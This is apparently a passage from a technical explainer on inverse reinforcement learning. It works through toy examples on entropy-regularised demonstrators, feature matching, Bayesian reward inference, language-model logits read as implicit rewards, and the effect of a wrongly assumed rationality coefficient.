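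They also recorded people driving a simulated car in three styles. The reward learned from aggressive driving produced an average speed of 158.1 km/h, compared with 158.2 km/h for the people. The reward learned from tailgating fit less well, producing an average of 97.5 km/h compared with 115.3 km/h for the people.

*Layered Hybrid Inverse Optimal Control* combines local and global methods for a robot arm with seven joints. It first reduces possible movements to paths on a graph, where maximum entropy methods can compare very different routes. It then samples from the resulting distribution and improves each sample locally.

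### Slopes of the log-density

A soft-optimal policy need not be Gaussian for its shape to reveal something about value. Since lambda × ln pi(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) and V does not depend on the action, taking the derivative with respect to a gives

∇ₐ ln pi(a | s) = ∇ₐ Q(s, a) / lambda

The slope of the log-density is called the *score*. For the crane operator it is −4(a − m), which again gives c/lambda = 4. The identity also holds for policies with several peaks, and using it doesn't require integrating over actions.

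*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to *diffusion policies*, neural networks that generate an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. The network learns to predict noise that has been added to demonstrated actions. Reversing the prediction's sign and rescaling it gives an estimate of the score. Chen and colleagues train a second network so that its slopes match this estimate, which gives them Q without repeatedly solving for the best policy.

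Strictly, the network estimates the score of the noisy actions, so the inferred c/lambda depends on the noise level. If the operator's actions are scaled down to match the noise, as is standard, the inferred value is 3.5 instead of 4 when the noise variance is 0.05, and 1.6 when it is 0.5. Chen and colleagues' derivation relies on the noise being small, but their training objective samples noise levels uniformly from the whole range. They also require Q to be higher at each demonstrated action than at slightly altered copies. This suits an expert who rarely errs, but a Boltzmann demonstrator often takes actions when nearby ones have higher Q.

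The slopes also don't determine the level of Q in each state, which is the same freedom as the arbitrary v. Chen and colleagues choose levels that keep the implied rewards small along recorded transitions, and set the value of finished tasks to zero. Within a state, we can compare the heights of two separate peaks only by adding up the slopes across the gap between them. For the cyclist, this requires knowing the score in the middle of the obstacle, where there are no demonstrations.

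On six simulated tasks, including mazes and robot manipulation, the inferred rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true ones, compared with 0.69 for the best of eight other methods. Training was usually two to three times as fast as with the fastest alternative. The tests used the original environments, so they do not show whether the chosen levels would give good predictions if the dynamics changed.

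The identity holds in this form only if all actions have equal weight before reward is considered. Chen and colleagues allow for a reference policy, whose score the observer must subtract from the observed policy's score. Suppose the crane operator's reference policy is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the loads land around 1.5 with variance 0.25. The reward then has c/lambda = 3 and peaks at 2, whereas an observer who ignored the reference policy would infer c/lambda = 4 and a peak at 1.5.

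### When the spread is not a choice

So far, the variance has given information about the reward because the demonstrator takes lower-reward actions less often. But actions also vary for other reasons, such as wind swinging a crane or an operator's hands shaking. Many methods use a Gaussian policy only as a convenient description of such variation, or of noise that a learning algorithm adds to explore, and in those cases the variance gives no information about the reward.

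One family of these methods assumes that the demonstrator has adjusted the policy's parameters θ to maximise ordinary expected reward J(θ), with no entropy bonus. At a maximum, the gradient of J is zero. Pirotta and Restelli (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization*, therefore look for the reward that makes the gradient at the expert's parameters as small as possible. If the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights w, the problem, as *Learning to drive via Apprenticeship Learning and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) formulates it, is to choose the w that minimises

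‖∇_θ J(θ, w)‖²

Setting every weight to zero would solve this trivially, so the analyst must also fix the scale of w. The gradient calculation generally needs a policy with some randomness. *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* (2023) notes that adding zero-mean Gaussian noise can provide that randomness.

Suppose the builders want the load at 2, but swinging the crane further from 0 takes more effort, so the reward for landing the load at a is −w₁(a − 2)² − w₂a². The operator aims at θ, and noise of fixed variance moves the load. Setting the derivative of expected reward to zero gives w₁(2 − θ) = w₂θ. If θ is 1.5, then w₁ is three times w₂, whatever the variance.

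A Boltzmann observer would infer the same ratio from the mean. From a variance of 0.25, they would also conclude that w₁ = 1.5 × lambda and w₂ = 0.5 × lambda. The gradient method gives only the ratio. It also fails if the analyst treats the standard deviation as a parameter the operator has optimised. Any operator who cares about errors would reduce the standard deviation to zero, so if it is not zero, the gradient vanishes only for a flat reward.

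A zero gradient is necessary for an optimum but does not guarantee one. If the signs of w₁ and w₂ are reversed, the gradient stays zero, but θ becomes the worst place to aim. Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli's *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* first finds all the rewards with zero gradient, then uses second derivatives to choose the one that most heavily penalises departures from the expert's policy. This rules out the reversed signs, but the preference for heavy penalties is an assumption, much like Ng and Russell's preference for wide margins.

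An observer can learn more from someone who has not yet reached the optimum. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume that a learner updates the policy by

θ_new = θ_old + α × ∇_θ J(θ_old, w)

where α is the learning rate. Suppose a new operator aims first at 0, then at 0.6 and then at 0.96, with α = 0.1. The first step implies that w₁ = 1.5, and the second that w₂ = 0.5. If the observer does not know α, only its products with the weights are determined, so the learning rate hides the scale of the reward much as the temperature does in a Boltzmann model.

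Ramponi and colleagues prove that, for a Gaussian policy whose mean is linear in known features, the error in the estimated reward weights shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of trajectories. In a grid world, their method recovered the weights, up to scale, from four kinds of learner, only one of which followed the gradient directly. An earlier method, which assumed soft-optimal improvement, failed on the gradient-following learner. On two simulated robots, their method also found useful rewards, though a new agent trained on one of these rewards learned slowly. They gave their method a few relevant reward features and the earlier one a general neural network, so the robot results are weaker evidence that the assumption about learning made the difference.

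An observer who treats motor noise as part of a demonstrator's choice will infer that the demonstrator cares less about errors than they do. Suppose the crane operator's intended landing points have a variance of 0.25, as before, and wind adds another 0.25. The observer measures a variance of 0.5 and infers that c/lambda is 2, half its true value of 4.

If the same happens to the lane-keeping driver, every coefficient of the inferred reward is halved. The observer still learns how the driver trades position against steering but underestimates the weights on both relative to the temperature. If the noise is uneven, the observer also gets the trade-offs wrong. For example, if wind moves loads sideways but not forwards, the observer will conclude that the operator cares half as much about sideways errors.

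An experimenter cannot separate the two sources of variance using a log from one setting, but could double the penalty for errors and measure the variance again. If the higher penalty does not change the operator's temperature, the variance from the operator's choices should fall from 0.25 to 0.125 while the variance from the wind stays at 0.25, so the total should fall from 0.5 to 0.375.

### Other entropies

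Even with no motor noise, a Gaussian policy implies a quadratic value only if the demonstrator's bonus for randomness is the ordinary entropy, named after Claude Shannon. Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that maximise expected reward minus a penalty Ω, which can be any strongly convex function of the action probabilities. They prove that one reward that explains a policy is

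r(s, a) = Ω'(a) − E[Ω'] + Ω

where Ω'(a) is the rate at which the penalty rises with the probability of a, and E is the average over the policy's own actions. Potential shaping gives further solutions. For Shannon entropy with weight lambda, the formula reduces to lambda × ln pi(a | s).

Their main alternative is *Tsallis entropy*, a family with an index q that includes Shannon entropy at q = 1. At q = 2 it is 1 − ∫ pi(a)² da, and the formula gives 2 × lambda × pi(a) plus a constant. The reward is then proportional to the density itself, so a Gaussian policy implies a bell-shaped reward instead of a parabola. For the crane operator with a standard deviation of 0.5 and lambda at 1, the inferred costs are:

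| Size of miss | Cost under Shannon entropy | Cost under Tsallis entropy, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 1 m | 2.0 | 1.38 |
| 1.5 m | 4.5 | 1.58 |
| 3 m | 18 | 1.60 |

Lambda multiplies a different quantity in each column, so the rewards' shapes are more comparable than their sizes. A three-metre miss is four times as bad as a 1.5-metre miss under Shannon entropy, but hardly worse under Tsallis entropy. Both rewards explain the same policy exactly, so observing more loads would not help the observer decide between them.

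If the reward is quadratic, the two entropies lead to different behaviour. With c/lambda at 4, the density of the Tsallis operator's landing points is an upside-down parabola that reaches zero 0.91 metres from the target, so no load lands further away. The Shannon operator misses by more than 0.91 metres about 7% of the time. An observer who knew the reward could therefore tell the two operators apart, but in IRL the observer doesn't know the reward.

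Jeon and colleagues tested values of q from 1 to 2 on four simulated robots with Gaussian policies. The learned policies matched the expert's score on three of them. But when the researchers trained new agents from scratch on the learned rewards, the agents did not properly converge on the expert's behaviour. The researchers suspect that training was unstable because probability densities have no upper limit. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05 has a peak density of about 8 in one dimension and about 500 in three, and at q = 2 the reward grows in proportion to the density.

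## How is the reward computed from demonstrations?

The reward formulas for soft-optimal demonstrators require the demonstrator's exact policy, but an observer usually has only a finite log of behaviour. The observer must therefore search for rewards that make the recorded behaviour probable, and the noise in the behavioural model makes this search much easier.

Suppose the workshop operator runs the machine gently on 59 of 100 working days and hard on the other 41, and an observer who sees the log of those days knows everything except the repair cost c. If the operator were perfectly optimal, the log would have probability zero for every cost except 11/9, so the observer couldn't tell whether 2 or 20 is the better guess. A Boltzmann-rational operator takes every action with positive probability, so the log has positive probability at every cost. At temperature 1, the log is about nine times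 as probable with a cost of 2 as with a cost of 3, and far less probable with a cost of 20.

Each reward also has exactly one soft-optimal policy, so the observer needs no rule for breaking ties. Because that policy changes smoothly with the reward, a program can start from any guess at the reward and adjust it in small steps that make the log more probable. The Boltzmann-rational model is slightly less convenient because its likelihood has kinks where the optimal policy changes. For the workshop operator, the gap in action values widens by 0.31 per unit of c when c is below 11/9 and by 0.45 per unit when it is above.

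### Matching average features

Ziebart and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so a trajectory's total reward is w · φ(τ), where φ(τ) adds up the features along the way. In a deterministic task without discounting, the log-probability of a trajectory is

ln P(τ) = w · φ(τ) / lambda − ln Z(w)

Raising one weight increases the first term in proportion to how much of that feature the demonstrator used. It also increases ln Z, in proportion to how much of the feature the model expects. Averaged over the demonstrations, the gradient of the log-likelihood is therefore

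(demonstrator's average features − model's average features) / lambda

Suppose a courier has three routes, and the observer wants to know how much the courier dislikes minutes and turns.

| Route | Minutes | Turns | Courier's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 50% |
| 2 | 12 | 1 | 40% |
| 3 | 14 | 0 | 10% |

The courier averages 11.2 minutes and 1.9 turns. With both weights at zero, the model assigns each route a probability of one third, which gives averages of 12 minutes and 1.33 turns. At temperature 1, the gradient is −0.8 for minutes and +0.57 for turns, so a step of size 0.1 sets the weights to −0.08 and +0.057. The three routes now have probabilities of 42%, 32% and 26%, and the model's averages are 11.67 minutes and 1.58 turns, both closer to the courier's.

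This first step makes the weight on turns positive, as if the courier liked them, because the fastest route has the most turns. The weight on turns keeps rising until the penalty for minutes is so large that the model predicts more turns than the courier makes, and then the weight falls. The search ends at −1.27 per minute and −1.16 per turn, which reproduces the courier's shares exactly.

The same answer comes from finding the most random distribution over routes that has the courier's average features. The weights divided by lambda are the Lagrange multipliers for the constraints on the averages. With three routes, only one distribution has the right averages. A road network has far more routes than features, so many distributions match, and maximising entropy picks the one that adds no further preferences between routes. As with Abbeel and Ng's method, the model's average true reward then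 equals the courier's, provided that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features.

In a deterministic task, the log-likelihood is concave in the weights, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the global one. But it can fail to converge. For example, if the courier never took the third route, no finite weights would match the averages, and the weights would grow without limit. Allowing a small mismatch in each average prevents this and is equivalent to penalising the total size of the weights.

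Finding the model's average features takes the most computation, because a city has too many routes to list. Ziebart and colleagues instead work backwards from the destination to compute the action probabilities in every state, then forwards from the start to compute the expected number of visits to each one. Their map of Pittsburgh had more than 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions between them. The action probabilities depend on both the destination and the weights, so in principle the program must repeat both passes for every destination each time the weights change.

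In *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm*, Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2024) alternate between one step that improves the policy and one that improves the reward, rather than solving the whole control problem for each new reward. Their algorithm needs a simulator but no formula for the transition probabilities. They prove that on the order of 1/ε² simulated samples are enough to find a reward under which the demonstrator is within ε of optimal, counting the entropy bonus.

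Reproducing the demonstrator's action probabilities to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples. The shortfall in value grows roughly with the square of the error in the probabilities, so keeping that error to ε requires keeping the shortfall to about ε². Halving the tolerance therefore multiplies the number of samples by 4 if the goal is to limit the shortfall in value, and by 16 if the goal is to reproduce the probabilities.

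These results assume finitely many states and actions, a simulator that can start from any state and action, and learned policies that visit the relevant states often enough. The second result also assumes that the demonstrator visits every state. If no reward in the chosen class explains the demonstrator's behavior, some error remains however long the simulation runs. The bounds depend on the number of simulator samples but not on the number of demonstrations, so an observer can't use them to decide how many demonstrations to record.

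### Luck in the log

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do bound the number of demonstrations. They study a *min-max* version of the problem:

min over w, max over pi: (pi's expected reward + lambda × pi's entropy) − demonstrator's average reward

The soft-optimal policy for w attains the inner maximum, so the outer problem is to find the reward under which the demonstrator falls least short of that policy. The gradient of the outer objective is again a difference in average features. The problem is convex even when transitions are random, because the expression is linear in w for any fixed policy, and a maximum of linear functions is convex.

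In a deterministic task, this method and maximum likelihood give the same answer. With random transitions, they agree only with unlimited demonstration data, because the log-likelihood has an extra term for every transition, equal to the expected soft value of the next state minus the soft value of the state the demonstrator reached. These terms come from chance in the transitions and average out to zero as the data grows. They also make maximizing the likelihood a non-convex problem in general, because each is a difference between two convex functions.

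The earlier lottery shows the effect of the luck term. The safe action pays 2, the risky one wins with probability 10%, and the observer wants to infer the value of winning, which is actually 10. At temperature 1, a soft-optimal demonstrator gambles about 27 times in 100 and wins two or three times on average. Suppose that in one log of 100 choices the demonstrator gambles 27 times and happens to win five. Feature matching fits a reward under which the expected number of wins is five, so the model must gamble half the time, which requires a prize of 20. Maximum likelihood uses only the decisions to gamble or not, and gives an estimate of about 10.

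With 100 plays, the typical error in the inferred prize is about 8 for feature matching and 2.3 for maximum likelihood. Feature matching would need about 13 times as many plays to be as accurate. Ziebart and colleagues suggest reducing its error by running the fitted policy in the known environment and using the results to improve the estimated averages.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that with n demonstrated trajectories, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's trajectory distribution and the model's shrinks at the same rate, except for any part that no reward in the class can remove. Earlier bounds on the method's loss shrank only as 1/√n, so halving them took four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. In a deterministic task where some reward in the class is correct, the expected divergence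 is approximately d/(2n) for large n, where d is the number of weights. For the courier's two weights and 100 trips, this formula gives 0.01.

The proof assumes a task of fixed length, known transition probabilities and a reward that is linear in bounded features. It also assumes that every change to the weights alters the behaviour, which rules out potential shaping within the reward class. The demonstrator doesn't have to visit every state. A matching lower bound shows that no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate than 1/n in deterministic tasks. For tasks with random transitions, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method can be both as accurate as maximum likelihood and practical to compute.

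### A probability distribution over rewards

Fitting gives one reward, even when many rewards are compatible with the demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir instead assign each reward a prior probability and multiply it by the probability that a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with that reward would produce the demonstrations. Rescaling the results so that they total one gives the posterior distribution over rewards.

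Suppose the workshop owner thinks a repair is equally likely to cost 2 or 20, and the operator runs the machine gently on ten working days in a row. The posterior probability that the cost is 20 is 99.5%. If the operator had instead run it hard on one of those days, the probability that the cost is 2 would be 94%, because at temperature 1 an operator who faced a cost of 20 would almost never run it hard.

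Ramachandran and Amir prove that an observer who must pick one policy should choose the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward, because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the reward. With the improved bearing from earlier, which reduces the chance of a breakdown to one in ten, hard running is worthwhile if a repair costs less than about 10. After ten gentle days, the posterior mean repair cost is 19.9, so the owner should tell the operator to keep running the machine gently. After one lapse, the mean is 3.1, so the owner should recommend hard running.

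The posterior average also remains finite in cases where the maximum likelihood estimate does not. If the operator runs the machine gently for 100 days, the likelihood keeps rising with the repair cost. The posterior average is about 16 under a prior that treats all costs from 0 to 20 as equally likely, and about 26 if the prior extends to 40. Under either prior, the log makes costs below 9 very unlikely but provides almost no information about how high the cost could be.

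Other priors encode different beliefs about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Gaussian or Laplace distribution when most states have negligible rewards, and a distribution with peaks at both extremes when a few states are goals. For adventure games, they use a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states, because some differences between states, such as whether a door is locked, stop mattering once the player has the treasure. They also show that when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's wide-margin method amounts to choosing the most probable reward under a Laplace prior.

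Computing the posterior exactly is usually too hard, so the PolicyWalk algorithm takes a random walk over a grid of possible rewards, spending more time on the probable ones. It has to find the optimal action values for each candidate reward, but it saves computation by keeping the current optimal policy and updating it only when a step changes which actions are best. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, its estimates were substantially closer to the true reward than those of Ng and Russell's method.

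The published formula for the posterior mistakenly absorbs the softmax denominator, Σ exp(beta × Q*(s, b)), into a constant, although the denominator depends on the reward. Taken literally, the formula favours rewards that make the demonstrator's actions valuable in absolute terms, even if the alternatives are just as valuable. For example, it favours payoffs of 101 and 100 over payoffs of 1 and 0, although both produce the same choices. An implementation should therefore recompute the denominator for every candidate reward.

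Their proof that PolicyWalk runs quickly also omits the denominator, and it requires rewards no larger than about 1/N in a problem with N states. Rescaling a reward to meet this limit changes a Boltzmann policy, although they argue that the limit is harmless because rescaling leaves the optimal policy unchanged. With 1,000 states, a limit of 1/1,000, a discount factor of 0.9 and beta at 1, the odds between two actions could never exceed 1.02 to 1, so the theorem would cover only demonstrators who act almost at random.

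### Estimating the policy first

The methods so far search over rewards and compute a policy for each one. An observer can instead estimate the policy first and then look for a reward that explains the estimate, because the log depends on the reward only through the policy. Estimating the policy is an ordinary classification problem, in which a program learns to predict the action from the state.

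One such reward is always available. Setting v to zero in the formula for soft-optimal demonstrators gives

r(s, a) = lambda × ln pi(a | s)

Under this reward, every state has a soft value of zero, so the agent chooses by immediate reward alone and reproduces pi. An unrestricted search for the most likely reward could return this reward, which contains no information beyond the policy. To learn more than the policy, the observer has to add a normalisation.

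*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) introduces a method called GenPQR, which uses the general form of the anchor, a known average reward g(s) in each state under a reference policy mu. At temperature 1, the method solves

Q(s, a) = ln pi(a | s) − g(s) + gamma × (expected value of Q in the next state, with actions from mu)

and then sets

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − (average of Q in s under mu) + g(s)

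This Q is an auxiliary quantity, not the demonstrator's own action value. The equation is linear because it averages over actions, whereas the soft Bellman equation takes the log of a sum of exponentials. The observer does not need to solve a control problem.

Suppose the workshop operator is soft-optimal with a discount factor of 0.9 and runs the machine gently on 63.5% of working days. The analyst knows that gentle running earns 1 and a repair earns −2, and wants to find the reward for hard running. With gentle running and repairs as the reference policy, the first equation gives Q = −14.54 for gentle running, −11.09 for repairs and −13.54 for hard running. The reward for hard running is then −13.54 + 14.54 + 1 = 2, which is correct.

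In larger problems, GenPQR solves the equation by repeated regression. It starts with Q = 0, computes the right-hand side for every recorded transition, fits a function that predicts these numbers from the state and action, and repeats with the new Q.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose the normalisation by least squares. Of all the rewards that fit the policy, they take the one with the smallest average square, weighting each state and action by how often it occurs in the demonstrator's long-run behaviour. This requires no knowledge of any reward. Here are four rewards that all explain the same soft-optimal operator:

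| Normalisation | Gentle | Hard | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rewards for gentle running and repairs | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Average reward of zero in every state | 0.14 | −0.14 | 0 |
| Least squares | 0.11 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| Reward equal to ln pi | −0.45 | −1.01 | 0 |

In the original workshop, a single day of hard running is worth 0.35 less than always running gently under all four rewards. An observer who only wants to compare policies in that workshop can therefore use ln pi and skip the second step. With the improved bearing, hard running is the right choice, but only the first reward gives it the higher value. Least squares selects a unique reward, but only by convention, so it gives no evidence about which reward the operator has.

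Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use ln pi in this way to compute confidence intervals for comparisons between policies. Flexible machine-learning estimates of the policy and the transitions have biases that would normally make such intervals unreliable. Their method adds a correction that removes the leading effect of these biases, so the final estimate's error shrinks as 1/√n and its variance is the smallest possible in large samples. The method also covers the value of a policy under a normalised reward.

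The theory assumes a soft-optimal demonstrator with a known discount factor, independent trajectories, dynamics that do not change over time, and a positive lower limit on every action's probability. The intervals account for the limited size of the log, but not for a wrong behavioural model or normalisation.

Belomestny and colleagues bound the error in the least-squares reward. If the states have d dimensions and the soft action values have k degrees of smoothness, the squared error shrinks roughly as N to the power −2k/(d + 2k), where N is the number of recorded steps. With k = 2, halving the bound on squared error takes about 2.8 times as much data in two dimensions and 11 times as much in ten. They prove a lower bound with the same rate for rewards whose shaping term is known, so the difficulty comes from estimating the policy. The upper bound assumes that the demonstrator's behaviour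 settles quickly into a long-run pattern and that the observer knows the transition probabilities. They also give a version that estimates these probabilities, which adds error.

GenPQR's tests used simulated data in which one action, the anchor, had a true reward of zero. They compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that estimates value from only the transitions that follow the anchor. With 200 trajectories and a rarely taken anchor, the mean squared error in the reward was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a common anchor, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70. GenPQR's advantage therefore came mainly from using the data that DeepPQR ignored. In another test, a separate sample of states and outcomes supplied the average reward in each state. With 5,000 of these extra trajectories, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with the anchor alone.

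### Rarely taken actions

Methods that start from the policy take the logarithm of estimated probabilities, which magnifies errors when the probabilities are small. If an action's true probability is 50% and the estimate is 51%, the logarithm is off by 0.02. If the true probability is 1% and the estimate is 2%, it is off by 0.69, although both estimates are wrong by one percentage point.

Analysts often impose a minimum probability so that an action missing from the demonstrations does not get a reward of negative infinity. Their choice of minimum then determines how bad the unseen action looks. The logarithm is −6.9 with a minimum of one in a thousand and −13.8 with a minimum of one in a million.

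The guarantee for GenPQR reflects this problem by multiplying the error in the policy by a factor that grows as 1/√p, where p is the smallest action probability. A p of one in 10,000 contributes a factor of 100. Belomestny and colleagues use a sharper inequality, which replaces this factor with √(ln(1/p) + 2), or about 3.3 for the same p. But both bounds average the error over the actions the demonstrator takes, so an action taken once in 10,000 visits barely affects the average. The average can therefore be small while the reward for that action is badly wrong, and that error matters if a new environment makes the action attractive.

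A rarely taken anchor is an even bigger problem, because errors in its estimated probability affect every other reward. The anchor should therefore be an action that the demonstrator takes often and whose reward the analyst knows.

### Rewards read from language models

A language model generates text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. This can be described as a decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of token. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes how the model computes a number called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary and applies softmax to the logits. This is formally a Boltzmann policy with the logits as action values.

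In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train a model to give high probability to demonstrated responses, so it is the classification step of a two-step method. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that it is also a special case of an IRL method called inverse soft-Q learning, when there is no discounting and no additional penalty on the reward. If V is the soft value computed from the logits, then at temperature 1

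ln pi(token) = r(token) + V(next state) − V(current state)

The log-probability is therefore a shaped version of the reward, and summing it over each complete response to a prompt gives the same ranking as summing the reward. How the total reward is divided among individual tokens remains arbitrary. For example, adding 5 to every logit at one position changes no probabilities, but it raises the implied reward of the token chosen there by 5 and lowers the implied reward of the previous token by 5.

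*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) reformulates inverse soft-Q learning as maximum likelihood plus a temporal-difference penalty that links the value at one token to the value at the next. Such a penalty can help determine the split, but it does so by adding a preference that the demonstrations do not contain.

Li and colleagues then tried to improve fine-tuned models by training them further with the log-probabilities as the reward. The soft-optimal policy for the reward ln pi is pi itself, so this training changes the model only if the entropy bonus is dropped, which pushes the model towards its most probable responses. These tend to be short, because each additional token can only lower the total log-probability. Ten tokens with probability 0.5 each have a total of −6.9, while 100 tokens with probability 0.9 each have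 a total of −10.5.

To counter this, they subtracted the log-probability that the same model had given the token halfway through fine-tuning. The difference rewards tokens that became more probable in the second half of fine-tuning. Because the subtraction removes whatever the model had already learned by the halfway point, the result is no longer a shaped version of the original reward, and its usefulness has to be judged mainly by experiment.

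Li and colleagues tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 100,000 demonstrations. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the further-trained models to the fine-tuned ones in 55% to 67% of comparisons, depending on the model and the benchmark. Without the halfway baseline, the win rate was 40% to 51%, so using raw log-probabilities as the reward usually made the models worse. Putting the value terms back into the reward lowered the win rate by 2 to 9 percentage points. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to noise in the values, and one reason to expect such noise is that the level of the logits is arbitrary.

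In one example, a correct calculation of overtime pay was changed to multiply by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards of most other tokens barely changed. This suggests that the reward can be used to locate some mistakes. The win rates show that it is useful for training, but neither result shows that the model was optimizing this reward when it generated its answers.

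Treating a language model as soft-optimal is an interpretation unless the model was trained with a matching objective. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict text, and the softmax converts the network's outputs into probabilities. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a related proof that a model's logits are optimal action values for a particular IRL objective, but the proof assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations. Much of the text used to train language models comes from people with different aims and abilities, so it may not reflect a single reward.

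The interpretation is better justified when developers train a model to maximise a reward minus lambda times its divergence from a reference model. If that training converges fully, lambda × ln(pi / pi_reference) equals the reward the developers used, up to shaping.

Without such an objective, a good fit is not evidence for the interpretation, because the reward ln pi fits any policy with positive probabilities. A die has no goals, but if a loaded one lands on six half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time, a Boltzmann model fitted at temperature 1 assigns six a reward 1.6 higher than any other face.

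## What goes wrong when the assumed noise level is wrong?

An observer who uses a Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal model must choose a value for beta, the rationality coefficient, and many use 1. A wrong value can badly distort the inferred reward in experiments, although in theory it does almost no harm. The findings differ because the theory relies on conditions that the experiments do not meet.

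Skalse considers a demonstrator who follows the model the observer assumes, but with a different beta. For both models, the inferred reward is then a positive multiple of the true one, up to changes that don't affect behaviour, so it ranks all policies correctly. For example, an observer who assumes twice the true beta can fit the same behaviour with rewards half as large. The result holds even if the true beta depends on the reward function, as it would if people concentrated harder on tasks they cared more about. The guarantee doesn't cover errors in any other part of either model.

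The theorem requires the observer to know the policy exactly, to consider every possible reward function, and to be right that a single beta applies in every state.

### When the reward cannot be rescaled

Suppose the observer already knows the rewards for gentle and hard running, and only the repair cost is unknown. The observer can no longer halve or double all the rewards to make up for a wrong beta, so the whole error ends up in the estimate of the repair cost.

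If a repair costs 6, a Boltzmann-rational operator with a beta of 1 runs the machine hard on 10% of working days. An observer who assumes a beta of 0.5 infers a repair cost of 10.8. With the improved bearing, hard running is worthwhile if a repair costs less than about 10, so this observer would wrongly recommend gentle running. Overestimating beta can cause the opposite mistake. If a repair costs 12, an observer who assumes a beta of 2 infers a cost of 6.6 and would wrongly recommend hard running.

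A prior over rewards has a similar effect because it makes some reward scales more plausible than others. With enough data, a prior that allows every scale loses its influence, and the scale of the inferred reward can adjust to the assumed beta. With little data, beta determines how much weight the observer gives the demonstrations relative to the prior.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features and the weights are unconstrained, the likelihood depends only on beta times the weights. Doubling beta therefore halves the most likely weights and leaves their ratios unchanged, even with limited data or crude features. But if the scale of the weights is fixed and no candidate reward fits all the behaviour, beta determines which choices the observer treats as mistakes.

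For example, suppose an observer assumes that a cyclist either dislikes hills or doesn't care about them, and initially considers both equally likely. On nine days the cyclist takes the flatter of two roads, which has a reward 1 higher than the other road if the cyclist dislikes hills. On the tenth day the cyclist takes a very steep road, which has a reward 3 lower than the alternative if the cyclist dislikes hills.

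| Assumed beta | Odds that the cyclist dislikes hills |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 1 | 2.9 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 to 12 |

At a beta of 3, one wrong turn outweighs nine good choices. A good choice can at most double the likelihood of the "dislikes hills" reward relative to indifference, while a mistake that loses 3 units of reward multiplies it by roughly 2 × exp(−3 × beta), which approaches zero as beta grows. An observer who assumes very few errors therefore has to explain the wrong turn as a preference. If beta is too low, the observer learns less from each choice but can still dismiss the wrong turn as a lapse.

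The observer could avoid this problem by also considering a weaker dislike of hills. At a beta of 3, a dislike one third as strong fits the ten days exactly as well as the original does at a beta of 1.

### Experiments with a single beta

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested wrong values of beta in a setting where the reward's scale was fixed. An agent crossed a grid of 100 coloured squares, and the reward assigned a number to each of four colours. The vector of these four numbers always had length one, so no two candidate rewards differed only by a positive scale factor.

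They simulated people who gave demonstrations, compared pairs of trajectories or stopped a robot partway along its path. One observer always assumed a beta of 1, another knew the true value, and a third estimated it from earlier tasks with known rewards. Each observer then received five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward. The researchers measured *regret*, scaled so that the best policy scores 0 and a random one scores 1.

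When the simulated people were much noisier than the default observer assumed, it had clearly higher regret than the other two observers, which performed about equally well. When the people were less noisy than assumed, the default caused little extra regret but increased the error in the estimated rewards. Underestimating beta was therefore safer for choosing actions than for measuring preferences.

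Ghosal and colleagues support this asymmetry with a bound. If a choice loses d under the true reward, its probability is at most exp(−beta × d), so the true reward becomes exponentially less plausible as the assumed beta rises. The hilly road example shows the same effect.

Their further claim that underestimating beta is harmless when the person never errs is false in general. They argue that the true reward is then a most likely reward at any assumed beta, but their proof omits the softmax denominator, as Ramachandran and Amir's formula did. In the earlier example of ten gentle days in a row, a perfect operator would behave that way whether a repair cost 2 or 20, but an observer who assumed a beta of 1 was 99.5% sure that it cost 20. Underestimating beta can therefore make a careful person's preferences look much stronger than they are.

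Estimating beta also helped with some simulated people who did not follow the Boltzmann model at all. One was short-sighted and gave too much weight to the highest reward along a path. Regret was 0.37 with the default beta, 0.11 with an estimated beta and 0.05 with a correct model of both biases. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the last two are hard to tell apart. Estimating beta made little difference for people who were too optimistic about random outcomes.

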